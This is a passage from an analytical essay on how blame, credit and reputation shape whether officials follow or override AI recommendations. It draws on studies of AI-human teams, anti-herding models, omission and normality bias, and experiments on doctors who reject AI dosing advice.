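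In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people hold someone more responsible for a mistake when that person's teammate is an AI rather than a human. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a mistake that a two-member team at a bank had made with loan applications. Nothing in the stories indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human they were judging, or for themselves if the story put them on the team.

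| Mistake | Person judged | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Other | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
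| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The rows on judgments of other people matter most here, since voters judge officials from outside. In those rows, people put roughly two-thirds of the responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI, compared with a little over half when it was another person. The gap was similar for serious fraud and a clerical error.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this partly to perceived autonomy. People see the AI as working within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who was free to question the result. In the second study, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that an AI teammate added to the human's score. The researchers found no sign that the effect came from a threat to people's self-worth or the belief that AI lacks a mind.

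The studies all concern bank lending and were not preregistered. The slider also forces participants to take responsibility from one teammate to give it to the other, so they couldn't blame both fully. An adviser also differs from a teammate. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when a decision-maker followed advice to behave well toward others, people shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one (37.5 against 35.0). They did not punish decision-makers any less for following a human than for following an AI. If that holds for government, a minister loses little protection from blame when an AI replaces a civil servant as adviser.

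### Public support for AI in politics

In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues asked people in the UK and Japan how far they would support two uses of AI: helping members of parliament to decide better, and making the decisions in politicians' place. Respondents rated each on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The final samples were 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. A companion paper, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), used the same surveys, with slightly different final samples, to report views on AI in administrative work.

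| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Helping parliamentarians decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Deciding for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Simple, routine administrative tasks | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | 2.75 |

People prefer AI that helps politicians to AI that replaces them, especially in the UK, where nearly four in five respondents rejected replacement outright. In Japan, the gap between the two averages is only about a quarter of a point. But even support for AI that helps parliamentarians is weak, with averages below the midpoint of 3 in both countries and almost half of the British respondents not supporting it at all. Routine administration in Japan is the only use whose average reaches the midpoint, so a caseworker who follows an AI on simple forms probably risks less blame than a minister who follows one on an evacuation.

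Support was also higher among people who saw AI as beneficial and lower among those who feared it. British graduates were more favourable than other people to AI that helps MPs but less favourable to AI that decides for them, which suggests that at least some voters take the distinction seriously.

The survey measured support for uses of AI, and someone who dislikes a practice won't necessarily blame a politician when it goes wrong. A minister who considers a recommendation and then signs the order is formally getting help from the AI, not letting it decide. Opposition to AI that decides matters only if people think the signature was a formality, so this argument depends heavily on the one about abdication. Voters who object to any AI advice could also hold the consultation against a minister who overrode the recommendation.

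### Why blame for following is not enough

The main reply is that an official deciding whether to follow the AI or override it cares about the difference in blame between the two. Evidence that people blame officials for following the AI doesn't show that they blame officials less for overriding it.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the official had to be about 59% sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it. Suppose the public becomes angrier, and officials lose 3 more points of reputation for every failure. Following the AI would then offer little protection, because an official would lose 9 points instead of 6 when it failed. But they would also lose 13 points instead of 10 for a failed override, so the threshold would only fall to about 57%. If the 3 extra points were a penalty for abdication, and applied only to failures from following, the threshold would fall to 52%.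 A penalty of 4 points would bring it to 50% and remove the distortion. With a larger penalty, officials would start overriding recommendations they thought were probably right.

So a penalty for abdication could remove the incentive to follow the AI, if it is large enough and applies only to people who follow. The manual-mode and team experiments can't establish this, because none of them included anyone who wrongly overrode the AI. Their explanations might even predict more blame for that person. After a failed override, a better alternative is easy to imagine because the AI recommended one, and the official looks like the sole cause of the harm.

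The car experiments allow a rough comparison between wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly failing to override it. In some of the stories, the machine was on a safe course and the human backup wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Regression estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), imply that in the first study a human who wrongly overrode the car received a rating of about 86, and one who wrongly failed to override it about 75. In the second study the ratings were about 83 and 70. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the human who wrongly overrode the car was rated slightly lower, at about 38 compared with 42.

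A person who wrongly overrides the machine makes the mistake alone, while one who wrongly follows it makes the same mistake as the machine. Because of this difference, and because overriding also meant physically swerving, the gap in blame is poor evidence of omission bias. But officials face the same asymmetry whenever they decide whether to trust an AI system, and extra blame for being wrong alone would discourage overrides just as effectively as omission bias would. So in the two studies with a clear mistake, following the machine gave people some protection, though they were still blamed heavily.

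## The case that officials gain by deviating

Suppose that in version A of the storm, the minister rejects the AI's advice to keep residents at home and orders an evacuation, and then the wall fails. Everyone can see that people would have died if the minister had followed the AI, so the rescue is clearly the minister's own achievement. In version B, a minister who follows the AI's advice to evacuate saves the same town, but people may give much of the credit to the system and its engineers. An official who wants to look competent, or who needs an achievement to campaign on, therefore has a reason to override the AI, sometimes even when it is probably right.

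The political scientist David Mayhew described the electoral side of this incentive in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He argued that members of the US Congress who want re-election put much of their effort into credit claiming, which means persuading voters that they personally caused the government to do something desirable. The claim has to be believable, so one legislator among hundreds can hardly take credit for national economic growth but can take credit for a new bridge in the home district.

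A minister who follows an AI recommendation has a weaker claim to credit for the result, because the result could be due to the AI instead. A legislator with hundreds of colleagues has the same problem. A minister who overrides the AI can claim the result as their own. In Weaver's theory, politicians would often give up this chance for credit to avoid blame, so the two theories differ on how much politicians value credit relative to avoiding blame.

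### Why contradicting advice can look like ability

The economist Gilat Levy explained how contradicting a recommendation could impress observers even if they don't particularly like rebels. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy 2004) found that decision-makers who care about their reputation contradict recommendations and other public information too often, a tendency known as anti-herding. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy 2005) applied the idea to a judge who can follow or contradict earlier rulings that are informative but not binding. An AI recommendation could play the same role as those rulings.

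In the court model, everyone knows what the earlier rulings say and how reliable they are. The judge also forms a private reading of the case. The accuracy of these readings varies from judge to judge, spread evenly from no better than a coin toss to always right. Judges know their own accuracy, but the evaluator, who might be on a promotions committee, doesn't know it and can't see the private reading. The judge cares only about the evaluator's estimate of that accuracy.

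A judge whose reading agrees with precedent follows it. When the two disagree, a judge who cared only about being right, and ignored the possibility of an appeal, would contradict precedent only if their own reading was more reliable. The evaluator understands this and so takes contradiction as a sign of ability. Following precedent is much poorer evidence of ability, because weak judges do it too. Somewhat weaker judges therefore have a reason to contradict precedent to look able.

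In an example based on Levy's assumptions, precedent is right 14 times out of 15, or about 93% of the time, and the evaluator always learns the right answer afterwards. Judges who only wanted to be right would need an accuracy above 93% to contradict precedent, while those who only want to impress the evaluator do so at any accuracy above 60%. The evaluator initially estimates every judge's accuracy at 75% and revises that estimate as follows.

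| Ruling | Estimated accuracy if right | Estimated accuracy if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts precedent | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Follows precedent | 75.3% | 63.1% |

A judge gains almost nothing by following precedent when it is right, and loses less than two points by contradicting it when it is right. A judge who is right 90% of the time overall has only a 39% chance of being right when disagreeing with precedent, but still gains on average by contradicting it.

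The weakest judges don't copy this behaviour, because they would be wrong too often. A judge whose reading of cases is no more accurate than a coin toss has a 1-in-15 chance of being right when contradicting precedent. That judge can expect an estimate of 73.9% from contradicting precedent and 74.5% from following it, and so follows it. Because the weakest judges follow precedent, contradicting it remains a sign of ability.

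The distortion persists no matter how reliable precedent becomes. Levy calculates that the accuracy a judge needs to contradict precedent never rises above 62.5%. If only brilliant judges contradicted precedent, the evaluator would think more highly of a judge who contradicted it wrongly than of one who followed it correctly, so every judge would want to contradict it.

### Declining advice and distorting it

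Levy's 2004 model also predicts that some decision-makers will refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. *Reputation and Information Aggregation* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2019) gives a reason that fits the storm well. A decision-maker will probably follow very good advice whatever they privately think, so observers won't attribute a correct decision to the decision-maker's own ability. A minister who decides without the AI keeps that credit but makes a worse decision.

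In the model in Levy's *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), advisers respond by distorting what they report, even if they care only about the outcome, because they expect the decision-maker to contradict them too often. An engineer who thinks the minister will move away from any firm recommendation has a reason to misstate the estimate, hoping that the minister's correction will lead to the right decision. The model does not assume that decision-makers and advisers compete for pay or a future job.

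A minister who is moderately concerned about reputation can get better advice than one who isn't concerned at all. Catonini and Stepanov assume that advisers also want to look competent. If a minister asks about everything, advisers learn nothing about the minister's own doubts from a request, and they may just repeat the accepted view. But when concern for reputation makes a minister reluctant to ask, a request suggests that something has contradicted the accepted view, so advisers have more reason to say what they really think.

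### How well an AI adviser fits the model

An AI adviser meets one of Levy's conditions unusually well, provided that outsiders can see its recommendation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog 2025) points out that AI recommendations leave a durable record, whereas it is hard to establish later who suggested what in a meeting. If the recommendation is confidential, as advice to a cabinet may be, overriding it can't impress outsiders. But a minister who controls the record could reveal the advice after a successful override and keep quiet after a failed one, and so get the credit without the blame.

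Decision-makers must also have useful knowledge of their own, and some must have more than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges, offers mixed support. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better and were more likely to use relevant private information. So some judges do have the ability that an override is supposed to signal. But a well-informed observer would have little reason to be impressed by an override alone, unless the better judges did most of the overriding.

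The judges in Levy's model know their own ability, but real officials may not. In the model in *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999), managers herd when they have no private information about their ability and anti-herd when they have enough of it. An official who has never seen their record compared with the AI's may be closer to the first case.

The predictions about strategic advisers fit an AI system least well. A system that estimates flood risk is unlikely to slant its answer to suit a vain minister unless someone has designed or trained it to do so. It may also send its recommendation automatically, so the minister cannot decline to receive it.

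Human advisers can still distort their advice when the decision-maker has an AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the AI will say but doesn't know whether the decision-maker will consult it. Suppose an engineer puts the flood risk at 12% and expects the AI to say 5%. The minister takes the engineer's figure at face value and, after consulting the AI, averages the two. If the minister always consults the AI, the engineer should report 19%, which brings the average to 12%. If the minister consults it half the time, the best report is 13.4%. The minister will then believe the risk is 13.4% without the AI or 9.2% with it, and neither matches the engineer's real estimate.

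AI may also strengthen officials' motive to contradict a recommendation, because it does the same kind of work they do. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that managers who regularly defer to an AI may suggest that their expertise is inferior or redundant. The strength of this signal depends on the kind of disagreement. If the AI finds a contract clause that a lawyer missed, the lawyer can accept the correction without seeming to lack judgment. But if a hiring manager and the AI both notice a gap in a candidate's employment, and only the manager thinks it matters, accepting the AI's view amounts to admitting that it has better judgment.

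In the model, highly skilled managers rightly keep to their own interpretation in such cases. Less skilled managers copy this behavior, even though the AI's interpretation is better than theirs. Li and colleagues conclude that hiding the AI's reasons can improve decisions. Even a skilled manager then has to consider that the AI may have noticed something new, so following it is no longer a sign of low skill.

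Almog provides experimental evidence that people worry about looking dependent on AI. He hired 450 US freelancers to identify objects in 50 blurred images and told them the AI was right 85% of the time. They chose an answer, saw the AI's, and could switch to it if the two differed. An evaluator would help decide whom to rehire at double pay. Some freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched.

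When the evaluator could see their reliance on the AI, freelancers switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong track record didn't remove the effect. They mostly feared that relying on AI would make them seem less confident in their own judgment.

This fear had some basis. Some of the rehired freelancers later evaluated other workers and had a financial incentive to pick accurate ones. They penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker who expected that penalty and cared only about the evaluation would keep their own answer whenever they were more than about 52% sure of it, although the AI was right 85% of the time. Workers' actual behaviour changed far less than that. The experiment is good evidence that deferring to an AI can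 look bad even to people who are paid to care about accuracy, but a freelancer labelling images has much less to fear from a mistake than a minister does.

### The override threshold

A more general version of the earlier reputation example includes both the pressure to follow and the temptation to override. Let q be the official's probability that overriding is right, and assume that exactly one option succeeds and that everyone sees the result. Bo and Bf are the blame for a failure after overriding and after following, and Co and Cf are the corresponding credit for a success.

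On average, overriding brings the official qCo − (1 − q)Bo, and following brings (1 − q)Cf − qBf. Overriding is better for the official's reputation when

q > (Bo + Cf) / (Bo + Bf + Co + Cf).

The values in this table are invented.

| Public reaction | Bo | Bf | Co | Cf | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame and credit are all equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Extra blame for a failed override | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
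| Extra blame for a failed override, and more credit for a successful one | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

If both mistakes do equal harm, an official serves the public best by overriding the AI whenever q is above 0.50. With a threshold of 0.67, an official who thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong still follows it, so there are too few overrides. With a threshold of 0.41, an official who thinks there is a 45% chance that the AI is wrong overrides it, so there are too many.

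In both of the unequal cases, the official loses three times as much from a failed override as from a failure after following the recommendation. The difference between the two cases comes from credit. So even strong evidence that people blame failed overrides more, such as the ratings of drivers who wrongly took over from a car, isn't enough to show which way officials will lean.

Levy's judges are an extreme case of the same formula. In the worked example, the values measured from the evaluator's starting estimate of 75% are Co = 6.7, Bo = 1.7, Cf = 0.3 and Bf = 11.9. A judge therefore contradicts precedent whenever the chance that doing so is right is above about 10%.

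The best threshold is 0.50 only when both mistakes do equal harm. In version A it is 0.10, and a minister would have that threshold if the public's reactions matched the stakes, with 9 points of blame or credit when the wall fails and 1 when it holds. Bo and Cf would then each be 1 and Bf and Co would each be 9, which gives 2/20. A minister with a threshold of 0.41 would override far too rarely in version A, but too often when the harms are equal.

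### When nobody sees the rejected option

The formula assumes that the result of the chosen option shows what the other option would have led to. This assumption fails for detention, because no one learns what would have happened if the person had been released. A judge who detains someone against the AI's advice therefore can't be proved right and can't earn the credit that makes deviation attractive.

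Suppose a judge gets neither blame nor credit for detaining a defendant, but loses 3 points if a released defendant commits a crime and gains 1 point if not. With these payoffs, the judge will release a defendant only if the chance of a crime is below 25%, whatever the AI recommends. If overriding a recommendation to detain raises the loss to 5 points, the limit falls to about 17%. This judge will seem obedient when the AI recommends detention and independent when it recommends release, but in both cases is choosing the option whose mistakes stay hidden.

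Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about what an agent did from information about the consequences. The difference matters for anti-herding because an override can signal ability only if observers might find out if it was wrong. If nobody could ever learn the right answer, weak officials could copy able ones without risk, and an override would no longer be evidence of ability.

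But more exposure doesn't always reduce needless overrides. In Levy's court model, judges contradict precedent more often when the evaluator always knows the right answer than when the evaluator learns it only on appeal. Losing parties are more likely to appeal a ruling that contradicts precedent, so contradictions are checked more often than agreements, which discourages weaker judges from contradicting. An evaluator who always knows the right answer checks both kinds of ruling equally, which removes this extra deterrent.

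Li and colleagues find that revealing the right answer afterwards can improve decisions, unless the decision-maker cares almost entirely about reputation. This is compatible with Levy's result because Li and colleagues compare revealing the answer with not revealing it, while Levy compares checking every decision with checking mainly contradictions. Together, the two results suggest that a government worried about needless overrides should review overrides more often than agreements.

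The reviews would also have to be fair. Levy considers a higher court that sometimes reverses judges for contradicting precedent even when they were right. This makes judges contradict precedent more often, because a reversal no longer shows that the judge was wrong. Similarly, an inquiry that condemned every override of an AI might lead officials who mainly want to look competent to override it more often.

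### Leaders close to losing office

Leaders who expect to lose office have another reason to take risks. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, and George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in a 1994 article. A leader who will lose office after a defeat may prolong a failing war, because a bigger defeat would do the leader little more personal harm and a lucky victory could save the leader's career.

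Suppose ministers care only about staying in office, which requires 50 points of public approval. Following the AI successfully adds 1 point, and overriding it successfully adds 8. A minister with 44 points can stay in office only through a successful override, and so will attempt one however unlikely it is to work. Suppose also that a failure lowers approval by 2 points if the minister followed the AI and by 10 if the minister overrode it. A minister with 58 points would lose office only after a failed override, and so follows the AI even when it is probably wrong.

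The argument is about risk, and overriding the AI isn't always the riskier option. If the AI recommends a bold plan and the alternative is to carry on as before, a desperate minister may follow the recommendation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, 2025) models the opposite case, in which experts with high reputations are less willing to recommend risky options. Organisations are more likely to act on these experts' risky advice, so the experts' failures are more visible and do them more damage, while their successes don't bring a proportionate reward.

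Evidence from the courts gives the gambling argument little support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. But the gambling argument applies to judges who expect to lose, and many of these judges presumably expected to win. Detention also hides mistakes, so the judges may have been avoiding visible failures without giving the algorithm any special weight. If so, they should also have become more willing to override recommendations to release.

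## What observers treat as the default

People see an override as a deliberate act only if they treat something else as the default. In the storm example, they might compare the minister's decision with doing nothing, with the AI's recommendation, or with what the ministry usually does when a storm of this size approaches. The example hasn't yet specified the ministry's usual practice, so the table includes ministries with either habit.

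| Does the minister depart from this? | A: stays, as the AI advised | A: evacuates against the AI | B: evacuates, as the AI advised | B: stays against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI's recommendation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A habit of staying | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A habit of evacuating | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the ministry usually keeps people at home, a minister who evacuates them in version A departs from inaction, habit and the recommendation, and any of the three could explain extra blame for a needless evacuation. In version B, with the same habit, a minister who leaves people at home departs only from the recommendation.

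In *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Koehler and Prentice (2003) distinguish omission bias from normality bias, a tendency to react more strongly to bad outcomes that arise from abnormal circumstances. The two often reinforce each other because doing nothing usually preserves what is normal. They conflict when doing nothing is the abnormal choice, as it would be in version B if people regard following the AI's advice as normal.

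### How people decide what was normal

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argue that after an event, people work out what was normal by thinking of other ways it could have gone. An event seems abnormal when a different outcome comes easily to mind, and people react more strongly to a bad outcome if its causes were abnormal.

In one of their examples, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both had expected to miss their flights, but 96% of 138 people thought the second man would be more upset. It is easier to imagine him catching his flight.

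People also find it easy to imagine undoing unusual decisions. In another study, people read about a man who died in a car crash on his way home, and completed the sentence "If only...". Some read that he had taken an unusual route, others that he had left work unusually early. Among responses that mentioned the route or the time, more than 80% changed the unusual detail back to the normal one. Kahneman and Miller also describe an experiment on compensation for a man severely injured in a robbery. People recommended over $100,000 more if the robbery happened in a shop he had gone to only because his regular one was closed. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reported a successful replication of classic experiments on routine and exceptional behaviour, with 684 participants.

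Norm theory suggests that after a failed override, observers will often use the AI's recommendation as the reference point. The recommendation names a specific alternative, so they don't have to think of a better decision themselves. When following the AI leads to failure, they have to imagine the minister rejecting its advice, which is easy if the ministry usually evacuates or an engineer urged evacuation, and harder otherwise.

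The theory also implies that the reference point can change after the decision. If nobody outside the ministry knew about the AI, observers may start judging the decision against its recommendation once an inquiry publishes it. An earlier disaster can change the reference point too. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) found that people attributed more regret to action than to inaction when earlier results had been good or there were none. After an earlier loss, the difference shrank and could reverse. If people drowned in their homes last winter, doing nothing may look abnormal this year, whatever the AI recommends.

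Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never properly explained why inaction should be normal. Past behaviour, expectations and social norms, which are among the possible reference points they list, each have their own effect on regret, and the effects add up. In *Norm theory and the action-effect*, Feldman and Albarracín varied the social norms for action and inaction in four experiments and found that these norms affected regret. So an AI recommendation may influence people's reactions alongside other reference points, without having to replace them.

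Most of this evidence concerns regret, but an example from Kahneman and Miller shows why regret is a poor guide to blame. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift and is robbed. Asked who would feel more regret, 88% of people chose Jones, but 77% thought others would criticise Smith more. Similarly, when an override fails, a minister who has never overridden the AI before may feel worse than one who does so every month, but critics may be harsher on the habitual overrider.

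### Inaction and the existing situation

In most experiments on omission bias, doing nothing also keeps things as they are. Ritov and Baron separated the two in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992) by writing scenarios in which a change happens unless someone acts to stop it. The automatic evacuation order likewise takes effect unless someone stops it.

People reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by action than by inaction, whether or not the action preserved the existing situation. They also preferred inaction even when it led to change. Baron and Ritov add that, in the same work, people showed no preference for the existing situation when both options required action. When both options led to something new, people still preferred inaction. On this evidence, much of what looks like attachment to the status quo is a preference for doing nothing.

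Schweitzer's experiments, which Baron and Ritov also summarise, confirmed that people prefer omissions even when no option preserves the existing situation. But Schweitzer also found some preference for the existing situation when every option required action. This disagreement with Ritov and Baron matters for a judge, who has to sign an order either way. An order that keeps a defendant where they already are might have an advantage as the status quo if Schweitzer is right, but not if Ritov and Baron are.

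In the investment manager case, objecting to the switch was an act, even though it left the money where it was. The case is therefore closer to a minister cancelling an automatic evacuation than to version B. The high regret that people attributed to the investor could come from the act or from the departure from the default.

It also seems to matter little whether people end up better or worse off than they started. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, 68% of 62 students thought an investor who missed a better result by keeping his shares would feel better than one who missed it by switching. The figure was the same whether both investors made a profit or both made a loss.

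People may react to a change of course rather than to action in general. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor’s Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, asked people in Iran to compare someone who acted with someone who did not, in stories about investments, courses, jobs and parties during the Covid pandemic. Acting meant switching from one company or course to another in some stories, and choosing one for the first time in others. After bad outcomes, people attributed more regret to the person who acted by 0.58 standard deviations when acting meant switching, but by a statistically insignificant 0.16 when it meant starting something new. Each figure comes from only about 40 people, so the difference needs replication. If it holds, a minister who reverses a standing order to stay at home will be more exposed to blame than one who gives the first order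 of the day.

When a system only advises, observers could plausibly treat physical inaction, rather than the recommendation, as the default, at least when the official has the option of doing nothing.

### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Experiments about doctors are useful here because they compare usual practice with an AI's recommendation without involving physical inaction. They began with Price, Gerke and Cohen's (2019) argument that US malpractice law favours standard care and so could discourage doctors from accepting an AI's advice to depart from it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether potential jurors would also favour standard care when judging doctors.

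In a March 2020 experiment, a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor then accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying a lower risk of liability.

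Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They analyzed responses from 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults surveyed in 2023, and 248 German physicians surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts commonly leave the decision to a lay jury.

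| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care with AI backing | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard care against the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard care with AI backing | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | Misprinted |
| Nonstandard care against the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The published average rating from German physicians who judged AI-backed nonstandard care must be a misprint, because it lies far outside the seven-point scale. The accompanying tests imply that the true average was close to the 6.03 for AI-backed standard care.

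In the 2023 US figures, the rating is 0.42 higher when the doctor gives the dose the AI recommended, both for standard care (5.45 against 5.03) and for nonstandard care (5.16 against 4.74). The rating is also 0.29 higher for standard care than for nonstandard care, whether or not the AI recommended it. A doctor who rejects advice to give standard care loses both advantages, so the rating falls by 0.42 + 0.29 = 0.71. A doctor who rejects advice to give nonstandard care loses the first advantage but gains the second, so the rating falls by only 0.42 − 0.29 = 0.13.

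Tacconelli and colleagues found that the gap of 0.13 was not statistically different from zero and met their criterion for being negligible. A modest penalty remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.41. In 2020 the corresponding gap was 0.54, which was small but statistically significant.

The same calculation for 2020 gives 1.22 points for AI backing and 0.68 for standard care. US adults gave the AI's recommendation more weight than standard care in both studies, but both effects were much smaller in the later one. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The replication doesn't support that prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because the samples may differ in other ways. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants, mostly for failing attention checks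 or not finishing, compared with about a third in 2020.

The German public gave usual practice more weight than the AI's advice. Choosing standard over nonstandard care raised a doctor's rating by 0.44 when the AI backed the choice and by 0.21 when it didn't. The AI's backing raised the rating by 0.30 for standard care but only 0.07 for nonstandard care. German physicians were closer to the US pattern. They rated a doctor 0.72 lower for rejecting standard advice, and they saw accepting nonstandard advice as about as reasonable as accepting standard advice.

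Tobia and colleagues checked whether an average like this hid two groups, one that cares only about the AI and another that cares only about standard care. When the two considerations conflicted, ratings clustered around a single peak instead of splitting into high and low. And 77% of participants rated the importance of both considerations at or above the midpoint of the scale. Most people seem to use more than one reference point at once, as Feldman and colleagues' account would predict.

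Giving either dose is an act, so omission bias in the physical sense can't explain why people judged doctors more harshly for going against the AI. In this respect, these results support the case for extra blame.

But participants may have treated the recommendation as evidence about which dose was right, and not purely as a default. Tobia and colleagues note that the AI's advice turned out to be wrong when doctors accepted it and right when they rejected it. People may have blamed the doctors who rejected it for missing a good warning. The hospital in the story had also already made the AI part of its routine, and Tacconelli and colleagues describe it as the hospital's default system. A newly installed AI might carry less weight.

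Both studies used the same cancer story, which is weak evidence for conclusions about ministers. The treatment always caused harm, so the experiments can't measure how much credit a doctor would get for a successful override. They also didn't include a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether having the system reduces doctors' overall risk of liability.

A doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm. Suppose that rejecting the AI's advice raises the chance of liability after harm from 30% to 45%, but the doctor is confident that rejecting the advice lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 10%. The risk of liability is then 6% for accepting the advice (20% of 30%) and 4.5% for rejecting it (10% of 45%). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a penalty for overriding the AI matters mainly when the person deciding has only mild doubts about it.

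If voters judged ministers as US adults judged these doctors in 2023, ministers would be blamed for overriding an AI mainly when it recommended what the ministry usually does. The pressure to comply would strengthen existing habits. If the AI recommended something unusual, the minister would be fairly free to choose.

### When the machine is the usual decision-maker

The doctors' AI system was routine, but giving the standard dose was the older practice. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested what happens when people learn that an algorithm is the conventional way to decide. They told people that either a human or an algorithm had done the job for ten years, was the choice of 85% of comparable organisations, and was essential to the system.

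In the first study, 594 Americans read about a college admissions test in which either a human officer or an algorithm had to pick out 30 students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16. In the second, 605 people read about a check on loudspeakers that missed 12 of 30 faulty ones. Participants rated the error from 1 to 6 on a scale that combined its seriousness with their concern about continued use. They also chose whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future.

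| Conventional choice | Who made the error | Admissions: severity | Admissions: chosen for future use | Speakers: severity | Speakers: chosen for future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.23 | 55.5% | 4.68 | 48.3% |
| Human | Algorithm | 5.01 | 10.8% | 5.36 | 6.0% |
| Algorithm | Human | 4.60 | 18.0% | 4.93 | 7.2% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.91 | 19.3% | 5.16 | 30.7% |

When humans were the conventional decision-makers, people judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's, by 0.78 points in the admissions study and 0.69 in the speaker study. When algorithms were conventional, the gaps shrank to 0.31 and 0.23 but did not reverse. In the admissions study, the gap shrank mostly because people judged the human more harshly. This result is the most relevant to overriding, because a human error seems worse when a machine would normally have made the decision.

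The effect on choices was much larger. When humans were the convention, people strongly preferred to keep using a human who had made errors over an algorithm that had made the same errors. When algorithms were the convention, this preference disappeared for admissions and reversed for speakers.

Some of this may be sensible caution about change. People could reasonably assume that a method in use for ten years works fairly well and would be expensive to replace, and Tariq and colleagues accept that their design can't rule this out. The design also combines long use, popularity and dependence, so it doesn't show which matters most. The participants judged whoever made the error, and none judged an official who rejected a conventional algorithm's advice.

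### Regret about going against colleagues

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, came closer to that situation. They asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and can get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool. In each version of the scenario, either the employee's colleagues or a manager usually asks one of the two for help. The employee then chooses the analyst or the AI, and the client is disappointed with the report. Participants rated their regret on a scale from 1 to 5.

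Going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points on average, while using AI raised it by 0.89. The combined figures for the four situations show where the norm made a difference:

| Source of help | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Senior analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

People felt less regret about using AI when everyone else used it too. Their regret about asking the analyst was only 0.06 points higher when everyone else used AI, and that difference was not statistically significant. So a norm of using AI somewhat reduced regret for people who followed it, without adding much for those who didn't. Whether the norm came from colleagues or from the manager made no significant difference.

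If blame worked the same way, widespread use of AI would reduce the blame an official risks by following it, without making an override any riskier. But it may not, because the employee chose whom to ask and never rejected advice already given. Asking the analyst also provided someone else to blame, and participants who had gone against an AI norm often blamed the expert. A minister who overrides an AI while acting alone has no one else to blame.

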